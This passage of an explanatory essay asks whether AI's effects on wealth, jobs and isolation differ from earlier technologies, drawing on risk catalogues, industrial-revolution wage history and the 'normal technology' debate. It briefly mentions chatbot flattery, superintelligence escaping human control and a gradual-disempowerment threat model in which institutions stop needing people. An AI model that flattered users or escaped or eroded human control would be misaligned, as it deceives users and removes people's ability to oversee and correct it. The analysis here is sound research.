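# Whether AI's effects on wealth, work and social isolation are a distinct category of risk

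## The three effects and what would make them AI's own

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that learn from data to perform tasks such as writing, translating, recognising images or carrying out a series of actions. As these systems have spread, researchers and international bodies have linked them to three social harms: the concentration of wealth, the displacement of workers and social isolation. The usual claim is that AI accelerates all three. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* states without qualification that AI's development "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists and other experts, says instead that AI risks widening inequality, displacing workers and moving wealth from labour to capital unless countries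 also invest in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions.

Critics reply that these harms are familiar. Power looms put weavers out of work, computers did the same to typists, and people blamed television for empty clubs and churches decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They attribute the harms to technology in general, or to capitalism, and think "AI risk" is the wrong name for them. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides often mean different things by calling a harm AI's own.

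### What the three effects are

Wealth is the value of everything a household owns at a given moment (home, shares, pension, savings) minus its debts. Income is what the household receives over a year from wages, rents, dividends and benefits. Evidence about wages cannot settle a claim about wealth, because one can change without the other. If investors come to expect large profits from AI, shares in AI companies rise and shareholders become richer immediately, even if nobody's wage has changed. A young surgeon with student loans may have a high income and negative wealth. Wealth is also more unequal than income in nearly every country with usable data, because many households own very little.

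Economists often sum up either distribution with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). It is the average gap between every possible pair of people, counting each person's zero gap with themselves, divided by twice the mean. Two households with incomes of 20 and 80 have gaps of 0, 60, 60 and 0, which average 30. The mean income is 50, so the coefficient is 30 divided by 100, or 0.3. The coefficient doesn't show where in the distribution a change took place, so people who study concentration at the top usually also track the share of wealth that the richest 1% hold.

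National income can also be divided into the labour share, which is paid for work, and the capital share, which is paid to the owners of buildings, machines, software and companies. The United Nations panel's phrase about wealth moving "from labour to capital" refers to this split. How such a shift affects inequality depends on who owns the capital. A falling labour share enriches a small class of owners when few people own companies, but it would not if every citizen owned an equal part of every company.

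Displacement means workers losing tasks or jobs because a machine now does them. It often starts with tasks, as when software takes over a paralegal's document searches but the paralegal keeps the job. Unemployment figures don't measure displacement directly, because a displaced worker who finds a worse-paid job within a month may never appear in them, and unemployment can rise for unrelated reasons, such as higher interest rates. Researchers therefore look at employment, hiring and pay by occupation, and rank occupations by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed. That count includes jobs in which AI would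 help workers as well as jobs in which it would replace them, so it is not a forecast of job losses.

Social isolation is having little contact with other people, while loneliness is feeling a lack of connection. Researchers measure isolation with time diaries and by asking how often people see friends and relatives. They measure loneliness with questionnaires about feelings, the best known of which is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People can be isolated without feeling lonely, or feel lonely in a crowded dormitory. The difference matters more than usual with AI because people use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Such a chatbot could make someone feel less lonely every evening while also removing their reason to call a friend. Researchers would then find a benefit if they measured only loneliness and a harm if they measured only contact.

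### Four senses of "distinct"

Any claim about AI's effect implies a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Researchers have to estimate this counterfactual because nobody can observe it, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to do so. Under this comparison, calling a harm distinctively AI's can mean four things.

It can be a claim about *cause*, that AI makes the harm greater than it would otherwise have been. For example, a publisher dismisses translators it would have kept if translation software had not improved.

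The claim can be about *scale*, meaning that AI speeds up or enlarges a harm that was already under way. For example, call centres that were slowly shrinking might cut in three years the jobs they would otherwise have cut in fifteen.

A claim about *mechanism* is a claim that AI produces the harm in a new way. For example, someone might stop looking for company because a chatbot answers, remembers yesterday's conversation and is always available. Television could fill the same evening, but it could not converse with the viewer.

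Finally, *remedy* is the claim that the harm needs its own response. Television regulation has no counterpart to a rule about what a companion chatbot may do when a user tries to end a conversation. Unemployment insurance, however, pays out regardless of what eliminated the job.

Whether AI causes a harm, whether it does so in a new way, and whether the harm needs a new remedy are separate questions. Software might be the sole cause of a round of dismissals that calls for nothing beyond ordinary redundancy pay. A familiar mechanism could also need a new remedy because of its scale alone. If machines replaced labour in the old way but so widely that taxes on wages no longer paid for public services, insurance schemes that depend on those taxes would fail too.

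"It happened before" is a strong reply to only some of these claims. It counts against the claim that AI works by a new mechanism, provided that the earlier technology worked by the same route and did not merely end in the same result. It also counts against the claim that AI needs a special remedy, if the old remedies worked. It does not help settle whether AI is the cause. Looms displaced weavers in the nineteenth century, but that does not show whether software is displacing translators now. Nor does it answer a claim about scale, because judging whether things have sped up requires a past rate for comparison.

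The word "accelerate" means less than many who use it seem to intend. Someone who says AI accelerates job losses is making a claim about scale, and about cause only in the minimal sense that AI must have some effect on the losses to hasten them. The claim leaves open whether the jobs would eventually have disappeared anyway, and it doesn't specify a mechanism or a remedy. It also implies the critics' main point, that the trend was already under way, so listing precedents doesn't refute it.

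Speed alone can still do a lot of damage. In an imaginary occupation of 100,000 people, spread evenly over forty-year careers, 2,500 retire each year. If the occupation loses half its jobs over twenty-five years, it loses 2,000 a year, and employers can make the whole cut by not replacing everyone who retires. If it loses the same number of jobs in five years, it loses 10,000 a year, and three quarters of those jobs are held by people who were not about to retire.

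### How lists of AI risks file them

Since the early 2020s, researchers have drawn up dozens of catalogues of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) merged many of them into one database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The updated paper covers 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. The database has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 classifications, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The Repository sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

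None of the 24 subdomains is solely about wealth, work or isolation. Two subdomains of "socioeconomic and environmental harms" cover wealth. One is about power and benefits concentrating among the owners of the most capable systems, because few have the computing power, data, expertise and money to build them. The other combines inequality with lost or worse jobs, including cases where workers accept lower pay because an AI system could replace them. Isolation is in a different domain, human-computer interaction, at the end of the entry on overreliance: people who depend on AI systems may withdraw from human relationships, which weakens social ties. Each of the two economic subdomains appears in 41% of the source documents, and overreliance appears in 32%. The share that mentions isolation is probably lower still, because much of the overreliance entry is about misplaced trust in a machine's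 advice.

This division is older than the Repository. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, starts its history of such lists with six areas proposed by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. One area covered human-computer interaction and another covered environmental and socioeconomic harms. The division makes some sense, because isolation of this kind happens to people who use the product, whereas a translator can lose a job to AI without ever having used it.

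The Repository is of little use for testing whether a harm is AI's own, and Slattery and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. They count any possible misfortune "associated with" building or using AI as an AI risk, which is a weaker condition than any of the four senses. Their second classification, which they call causal, records whether a human or an AI system takes the harmful decision, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it comes before or after deployment. It does not consider what would have happened without AI or compare AI with earlier machines. They also took each risk as its original authors had presented it, so an entry shows only that somebody has worried about the harm in print. Slattery and colleagues complain that existing lists tend to rest on "arbitrary or ad hoc criteria".

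Bengio and colleagues use a much shorter list. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) They count two systemic risks: labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy, a person's capacity to set goals and act on them. They discuss inequality briefly under labour-market impacts. Social isolation has no heading of its own, and they cover companion chatbots and loneliness under autonomy, on the ground that emotional dependence can narrow a person's choices.

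Their summary of the evidence, which stops before December 2025, is cautious about all three effects. They find no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They say AI could widen inequality by shifting earnings towards the owners of capital. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show more loneliness and less social engagement, though other studies find relief from loneliness or no measurable change. They report that economists disagree about the size of future job losses partly because they disagree about whether AI will come to do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

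A risk qualifies for this list if it is "emerging", meaning that it arises at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the 2026 edition on that basis and kept jobs and autonomy. The criterion concerns how advanced the AI is and how uncertain the evidence remains, so a harm can meet it even if steam power caused the same harm in 1820. An earlier taxonomy, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), also used "emerging" without requiring that a harm be unprecedented, applying it to harms that researchers anticipate rather than "established" harms that they have already observed.

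The technology company IBM sorts AI risks by how new they are. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's catalogue of risks, which it built to give businesses a shared vocabulary. Each entry in the catalogue, IBM's *AI risk atlas*, is labelled Traditional, Amplified or Specific. The labels match three groups in an IBM paper on foundation models, the large, broadly trained systems behind chatbots: risks known from earlier AI, known risks that foundation models amplify, and risks intrinsic to their ability to generate content. IBM labels job loss Amplified in two entries, *Impact on Jobs risk for AI*, which covers generative AI, and *AI agents' impact on jobs risk for AI*, which covers systems that act on their own. In both, IBM treats job loss as a known risk that AI increases in scale.

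The test's weakness is that IBM compares new AI only with older AI, not with earlier technologies such as looms and typewriters. It classes student plagiarism as Specific to generative AI because earlier AI could not write an essay, even though students were copying essays long before there were computers and could also have a friend write one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a looser standard. Its guidance names 12 risks that are "unique to, or exacerbated by" generative AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), so a risk can qualify through either a new mechanism or a larger scale.

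The United Nations panel compares AI with earlier technologies, as the critics ask. It says many now regard AI as a general-purpose technology, economists' term for an invention that spreads through most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the internet are the standard examples. (General-purpose AI is a different term, for a single system that can do many kinds of task.) The panel says AI differs from these predecessors in several ways, including its speed of adoption, the concentration of the strongest systems in a handful of organisations, and its reach into cognitive and creative work.

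The panel says that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion. This comparison is uneven because the second threshold is ten times higher and ChatGPT arrived over internet connections that people already had. Bengio and colleagues cite a fairer one, based on surveys of working-age adults in the United States at similar points after each technology's first mass-market product. It also found that AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. But user counts don't measure whether people lose jobs or friends to AI any faster than they did to the personal computer.

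## The case that AI repeats what earlier technologies did

People who say that AI repeats history rarely mean that it is harmless. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of their position. Narayanan and Kapoor propose treating AI like electricity or the internet, as a powerful tool that takes decades to change an economy and that people can keep under control. Their use of "normal" includes transformative technologies such as electricity. They argue against those who expect a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people that might escape human control.

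### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor start by separating the stages through which advances in AI come to affect society. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt the product. Its spread into everyday use, called diffusion, continues as organisations, habits and laws change around it. Benefits and harms arise when people use a system, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not bring a sudden change in employment.

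People who think AI will repeat the pattern of earlier technologies expect delays at every stage of its development and adoption. A hospital tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous condition, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect the illness early. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to be safe enough for real roads before developers could collect the driving data that improved them further. Much of what a firm's employees know is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading.

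The main precedent for those who make this case is the electrification of factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source, left everything else in place and gained little. The gains came when they rebuilt factories around the production line, with power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took about 40 years.

In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities advance quickly. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to build better successors to themselves (recursive self-improvement). Narayanan kept the caveat about recursive self-improvement in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that reorganising work around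 AI would take decades and had barely begun even in software engineering, where AI agents have spread quickly. How fast AI is spreading remains in dispute.

This view of diffusion leads Narayanan and Kapoor to argue that, if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe. They call it speculative that an AI system might cause disaster by pursuing the wrong goal, because nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. They also expect such a system to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Inequality and job loss come about without any malfunction, when people and organisations use AI for their own advantage and it acts as an "amplifier of existing instabilities in our society".

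Narayanan and Kapoor call these harms "extremely serious", though unlikely to threaten human existence. One of Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference is headed "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". They want governments to redistribute the gains from AI, compensate people who lose out from automation, and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, a common proposal for containing superintelligence, because it would concentrate power further.

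By calling AI an amplifier, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it can increase the scale of a harm, but they doubt that the mechanism is new. They treat programming jobs the same way in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). In the United States, jobs that consist only of writing code were shrinking long before AI could write it, while jobs that also involve deciding what to build and answering for the result grew. They write that AI "merely accelerates" this trend. Their position is therefore closer than it may appear to that of people who warn that AI accelerates job loss.

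Isolation fits their account less well. Their list of large-scale social risks includes the erosion of trust but not loneliness, and in the guide they name AI companions among the effects that surprised most observers. They regard such surprises as typical of powerful technologies, including cars and social media. That precedent makes the surprise normal, but it doesn't show that any earlier technology affected people in the same way as AI companions.

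### Blaming the economic system

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of the view that capitalism is at fault. The journalist Ezra Klein asked him in 2021 whether people should fear superintelligent AI. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang replied that people who dread a new technology are usually worried underneath about "how capitalism will use technology against us". He was speaking of technology in general, though people often repeat the remark as if it were about AI alone. He added that technology and capitalism are now so entangled that it is hard to tell them apart.

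In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders treat a model that mixes up facts or can be fooled by simple tricks as a technological problem. They treat whether AI benefits people broadly, who pays for its electricity and whether publishers lose revenue to it as questions about incentives in a capitalist economy.

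Schneier and Sanders's main example is an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could use that time to listen to patients and explain things more fully, or the managers of the practice could give the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The software is the same in both cases, so Schneier and Sanders conclude that market incentives determine which one happens.

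They argue that AI can develop differently under other incentives, citing Chinese developers who give away smaller and cheaper models, and Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data with renewable hydropower. These cases show that AI developers respond to their circumstances, but not that employers would treat their staff any differently, since a medical practice could run Apertus and still dismiss four doctors.

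These categories are also hard to separate. Schneier and Sanders count flattery by chatbots as a technological problem, yet they attribute it to developers' choice to train models that please users. If a commercial motive makes something a capitalism problem, flattery is one too.

Even if they are right about the doctors and incentives decide the outcome, incentives alone cannot explain why the dismissals happened this year. Employing one doctor instead of five would always have saved the managers money, but before they bought the software, one doctor couldn't see that many patients. The dismissals required both the incentive and the software. The software stands out as the cause when one compares the practice before and after the purchase. If a second practice bought the same software and kept its doctors, the difference between the two practices would lie in their incentives or rules, and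 those would stand out instead.

In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2016) calculated when it paid British manufacturers to replace hand weavers with power looms. Allowing for stoppages, a good hand weaver averaged 65 picks, or passes of the shuttle across the cloth, a minute. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 averaged only 35 but still roughly covered its costs, mainly because hand weavers were earning unusually high incomes at the time, so replacing them saved a lot of money. Factory owners could also run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who worked it less than hand weavers earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn let each woman mind two looms. Allen calculates that if hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to pay, a speed he dates to 1822.

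Northern Ireland's linen trade supports Schneier and Sanders's argument. Power looms for cotton needed only minor changes to weave linen, but manufacturers in Ulster were still using hand looms in the 1840s because wages were so low. Death and emigration during the Famine then made workers scarce, and power weaving spread rapidly in the 1850s as rising wages made the existing machines more profitable.

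But Allen's calculations also imply that engineers can make it profitable to replace a worker even if wages, laws and the employer's motives stay the same. By 1860 power looms ran at 200 picks a minute, and a loom that fast was profitable at wages so low that an early power loom would have ruined its owner. Schneier and Sanders grant the general point when they write that "technology steers markets".

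Their argument is stronger as a claim about remedies. They propose taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law, charging companies for environmental damage and extending corporations' legal duties beyond majority shareholders. They acknowledge that these reforms are not specific to AI. A general reform can be the right response to the doctors' dismissal even though AI helped cause it.

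### Engels' pause

The claim that AI repeats history is reassuring only to the extent that earlier technologies turned out well. The longest record comes from Britain, where output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

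The labour share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its old level only around 1900. The capital share rose from 20% to over 40%, partly at the expense of landowners, whose share Allen counts separately. He explains both the fall in labour's share and its recovery with a model of the whole economy. New machinery increased the demand for capital, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%. In the model, savings come from property income, so higher profits paid for more machines. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose with output.

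Other historians dispute parts of this. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures imply, which would mean workers gained the most. Other explanations for the pause include bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, whose tariffs kept food expensive until 1846. If these explanations are right, some of the pause had little to do with machines.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that output per worker did grow faster than what wages could buy, but that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers bought rose in price relative to the things they made. An employer could then pay out the same fraction of sales in wages while the workers' families were hardly better off. On that reading, the Industrial Revolution is a clear precedent for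 a long delay before living standards improve, but a doubtful one for a shift of income from labour to capital.

### Weavers and Luddites

Average wages hide what happened to particular trades, and the cotton industry alone offers both a hopeful precedent and a grim one. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). All this cheap yarn needed weaving, and nobody had yet built a profitable power loom. Britain's hand-loom weavers numbered nearly a quarter of a million at their peak, around 1810 to 1820, and in the best years they earned two or three times a labourer's wage.

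Many economists of the time concluded that machinery creates as much work as it destroys. Even where this held, the gains and losses often fell on different people. Spinning machines took work from hand spinners, most of them women working at home, and created work for weavers, who were mainly men. Allen describes farm labourers' families falling into poverty when wives lost their spinning income.

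The weavers' own real wages then fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Weavers still made up 10% of Britain's male workforce in 1820, according to Allen's *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), so the trade would have appeared to be thriving if judged by jobs alone. Hand workers tended to stay in the work they knew while competition from machines drove down the price of what they made. Slow diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize, did not protect them.

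Power looms probably don't explain all of that early fall, since few firms had installed them by 1820. Weaving was also easy to learn, and the good years had drawn in thousands of newcomers. Even in the most famous case of workers losing out to a machine, it is hard to say how much of the loss the machine caused.

The damage also spread to other trades. Men leaving the hand loom took up stocking knitting, which was not difficult to learn either, and pushed down knitters' pay. By the 1840s poverty was endemic among them. Steam-powered machines cut the price of lace from 100 shillings a square yard to sixpence, a fall of more than 99%, and the women's trade of making lace by hand disappeared.

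The Luddites, who smashed machinery in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, lived through the same years. The stocking frames they broke in Nottinghamshire were a type of machine William Lee had invented in 1589, although people now use "Luddite" for anyone who opposes new technology. The knitters objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and who hired people without an apprenticeship. By Schneier and Sanders's test, that is a capitalism problem. In Lancashire, however, rioters attacked power looms, a recent invention. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

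### Computers and robots

Allen sees a second long pause in the United States after 1973, when output per worker kept growing but the average income of employees hardly rose. Computerised systems and robots replaced routine factory jobs that had paid well, and many of the new jobs in services paid badly. He gives some weight to consumers' shift from goods to services and a smaller role to imports from China and other industrialising countries.

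It was difficult to measure how much computers themselves affected wages. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), the economist Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who didn't. In 1997, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium in Germany, but they also found large premiums for workers who used pencils and for those who worked sitting down. Pencils presumably didn't raise pay in the 1980s, so part of the computer premium may have reflected the kinds of people who had desk jobs.

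In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo examined four decades of changes in relative pay. They traced 50% to 70% of the change to the falling relative wages of groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

Industrial robots are easier to study than computers because they can be counted and are concentrated in a few industries, such as car-making. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States from 1990 onwards. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. Using European figures made them less likely to mistake a purely American slump for an effect of robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people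 in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Before 1990, employment and wages in the areas that later proved most exposed had followed similar trends to those elsewhere.

They also found that robots had a different effect from other machinery and technology. All of it was technology introduced in the same country under the same economic system, so neither capitalism nor technology in general can explain the difference. The finding weakens any argument that AI must be harmless, or harmful, because an earlier machine was.

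### How long recovery took

British wages eventually caught up, but by many estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson cite, this took longer than an average working life. Much of the gain therefore went to the children and grandchildren of the people who had lost out. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers needed power as well as new kinds of work before they shared in the growth. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively in the early decades of industrialisation. Prosperity spread widely only after about 1850.

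In Allen's model of the pause, wages recover once capital has caught up, without any role for votes or unions. The stocking trade doesn't settle the disagreement, because pay improved when steam-powered factories replaced the old frames, but modern collective bargaining also developed in the 1860s. On either account, waiting for wages to recover would have done little for a worker who lost a trade in 1815.

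Acemoglu and Johnson's advice about AI reflects the same concern. The Carnegie Endowment's map of the debate about AI and jobs places Acemoglu beside Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", but he has never treated slow change as safe. Automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson help to direct. They think workers will share in the gains from AI only if AI gives them new things to do and they have enough bargaining power to claim a part.

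David Ricardo, an economist who lived through the weavers' collapse, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machines did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he withdrew that view in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him. In a letter that year, he considered machinery that could do all the work people do and concluded that "there would be no demand for labor". No economy has yet had such machinery, so the history of looms, computers and robots includes no example of an economy recovering from it.

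## The case that AI is a different kind of cause

People who think AI differs in kind from looms and computers expect it to become something like the machinery Ricardo imagined, which would make past recoveries a poor guide to what happens next. They make four independent claims: AI can take over thinking in general, it improves faster than people can retrain, it may itself do the new work it creates, and it can replace the other person in a relationship.

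### Thinking in general

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). A calculator does the sum, but someone still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI systems increasingly do that part too, and Kulveit and colleagues think they may become a better substitute for human thinking across a broad range of work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called AI "a general labor substitute for humans" at Davos in January 2026, according to the Miami Herald. He warned that it could disrupt finance, consulting, law and technology at once.

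The breadth of AI's abilities matters because displaced workers need other work to move into. Hand-loom weavers could take up stocking knitting because a power loom couldn't knit. A paralegal who loses a job to software might try bookkeeping or market research, but if the same software does those jobs too, changing occupations no longer helps.

AI would displace workers through a new mechanism if it became good at nearly all kinds of thinking. A paralegal would still lose the first job in the old way, to a machine that does it more cheaply, but could no longer find a second one in the usual way. If AI proves good at many kinds of thinking but not nearly all, the difference would be only one of scale, with more occupations hit at once and fewer alternatives left.

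### Faster than people retrain

*What about technological unemployment from AI?*, a short answer on the public information site AISafety.info, points out that workers whose jobs disappeared in the past could learn new skills because change was fairly slow. AI might automate jobs much faster. A person takes years to acquire expertise, and nobody can copy it directly, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and quickly retrain it for another task. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the expectation of automation may do damage. If students and employers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to master it, fewer people will have the skill, and employers will need AI sooner.

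The claim that AI is a different kind of cause is about scale. Amodei predicted in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of adoption sets the pace of job losses, however fast the models improve.

Amodei has qualified the forecast himself. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he gave two reasons for hope. One was the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something more efficiently can increase demand for it. The other was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the whole. If AI instantly does nine tenths of the work in a job, the remaining tenth still takes a person as long as before, so each worker can produce at most ten times as much. The employer could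 then keep everyone if customers wanted ten times the output, but might dismiss nine in ten if demand stayed the same. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so extra demand might come too late for people who had already lost their jobs.

Fortune reported in July 2026 that Peter McCrory, a data scientist at Anthropic, disagrees with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and says the disruption Amodei fears has not shown up yet. Both men think early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI are the most vulnerable. McCrory also accepts that standard economic models allow for something like that disruption if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

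### Slow but not normal

Olivia Helen S. (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, gives up the claim about speed but still rejects the view that AI is a normal technology. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She cares more about whether AI might change what it means to be human to a greater degree than any earlier technology did, and she thinks it might. In her view, we can learn something about institutions from how slowly they adopt AI, but very little about AI itself.

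She makes a similar reply to the comparison with electricity. Electrification may show that general-purpose technologies take decades to reshape an economy, but Narayanan and Kapoor still have to show that AI is one of them. She argues that AI differs from every earlier technology because it emulates human thinking rather than complementing it. She also objects to treating past false alarms as evidence of continuity, because that reasoning, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those people have already seen.

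Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. Olivia Helen S. disagrees, citing chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By her account, the person stopped adding anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machine's advantage in chess to its speed, and think that in many other fields people already perform close to the limit that chance allows. Her counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

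However, her contrast between complementing and emulating thought is too sharp. People once did calculations by hand for a living, and electronic computers replaced that thinking outright. Kulveit and colleagues' version of the contrast, in which earlier machines took over only narrow pieces of thinking, fits this example. Her disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly about the word "normal", which they use broadly. The larger disagreement is over whether people can keep AI under control without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, and she does not.

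### Doing the new work too

About 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Optimists expect AI to create new professions as well. Those who see AI as a different kind of cause reply that AI may take the new jobs too. Electronic computers replaced people who did sums, but they created work for programmers because they couldn't write their own programs. If an AI system replaces programmers, its code will still need checking, but another AI system might do that. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an imagined 2040 in which the promised jobs never arrived in large numbers because AI systems handle their own maintenance, optimisation and creative development.

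Olivia Helen S. doubts that there will always be other jobs for people to move to if AI can replace human intelligence and robots can replace physical labour. The best counterargument she knows comes from the economist Alex Imas, who expects people to spend more of their money on things whose value depends on a human having provided them. She replies that tastes change, noting that television largely replaced bards and that film and television now outsell the theatre by at least twenty to one. She says she holds this view weakly.

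Economists weigh the jobs that AI displaces against the new tasks it creates. If AI could permanently displace people faster than new tasks for them appeared, the mechanism would be new, because in earlier transitions the new tasks needed people. Different remedies would also be needed, because retraining and unemployment insurance are designed for people who can find another job. People who could not would need an income that did not depend on finding work.

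### The other person in a relationship

Printing presses spread culture, cameras recorded it, and telephones could replace visits, but all of them still connected people to other people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can take the place of one of those people. They write that most people lack easy access to "limitless affection, patience, and understanding" from others, and that developers can build AI systems that supply it. They point to AI romantic partners and to the growing number of people who describe general-purpose models as close friends.

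Of the four claims, this one most clearly describes a new mechanism, because it doesn't depend on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything. A chatbot only has to be good enough and available at the right time. But a new mechanism isn't necessarily harmful. An hour with a chatbot may replace a call to a friend or an hour alone watching television, and only experiments and careful surveys can show which is more common. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call a world full of AI companions and advisers "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry more that people would lose the ability to steer their own culture, and that society will need time to learn the new dangers, as it did with spam and social media addiction.

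### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues combine these claims into one argument about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Their argument requires only that companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI over people because it works better or costs less, whereas most accounts of such a catastrophe involve an AI system that seizes power.

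The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of income is about 60%. A café, for example, sells coffee to people who have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

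States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and extend the vote, and a government that orders its troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their citizens take less part in politics. Culture has a cruder limit on harm, since ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear along with those communities.

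Competition may then push institutions to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that leaves them to faster, cheaper AI systems, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Employers also owe minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve people's interests. People's deliberate means of control weaken too. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer can manage without the strikers.

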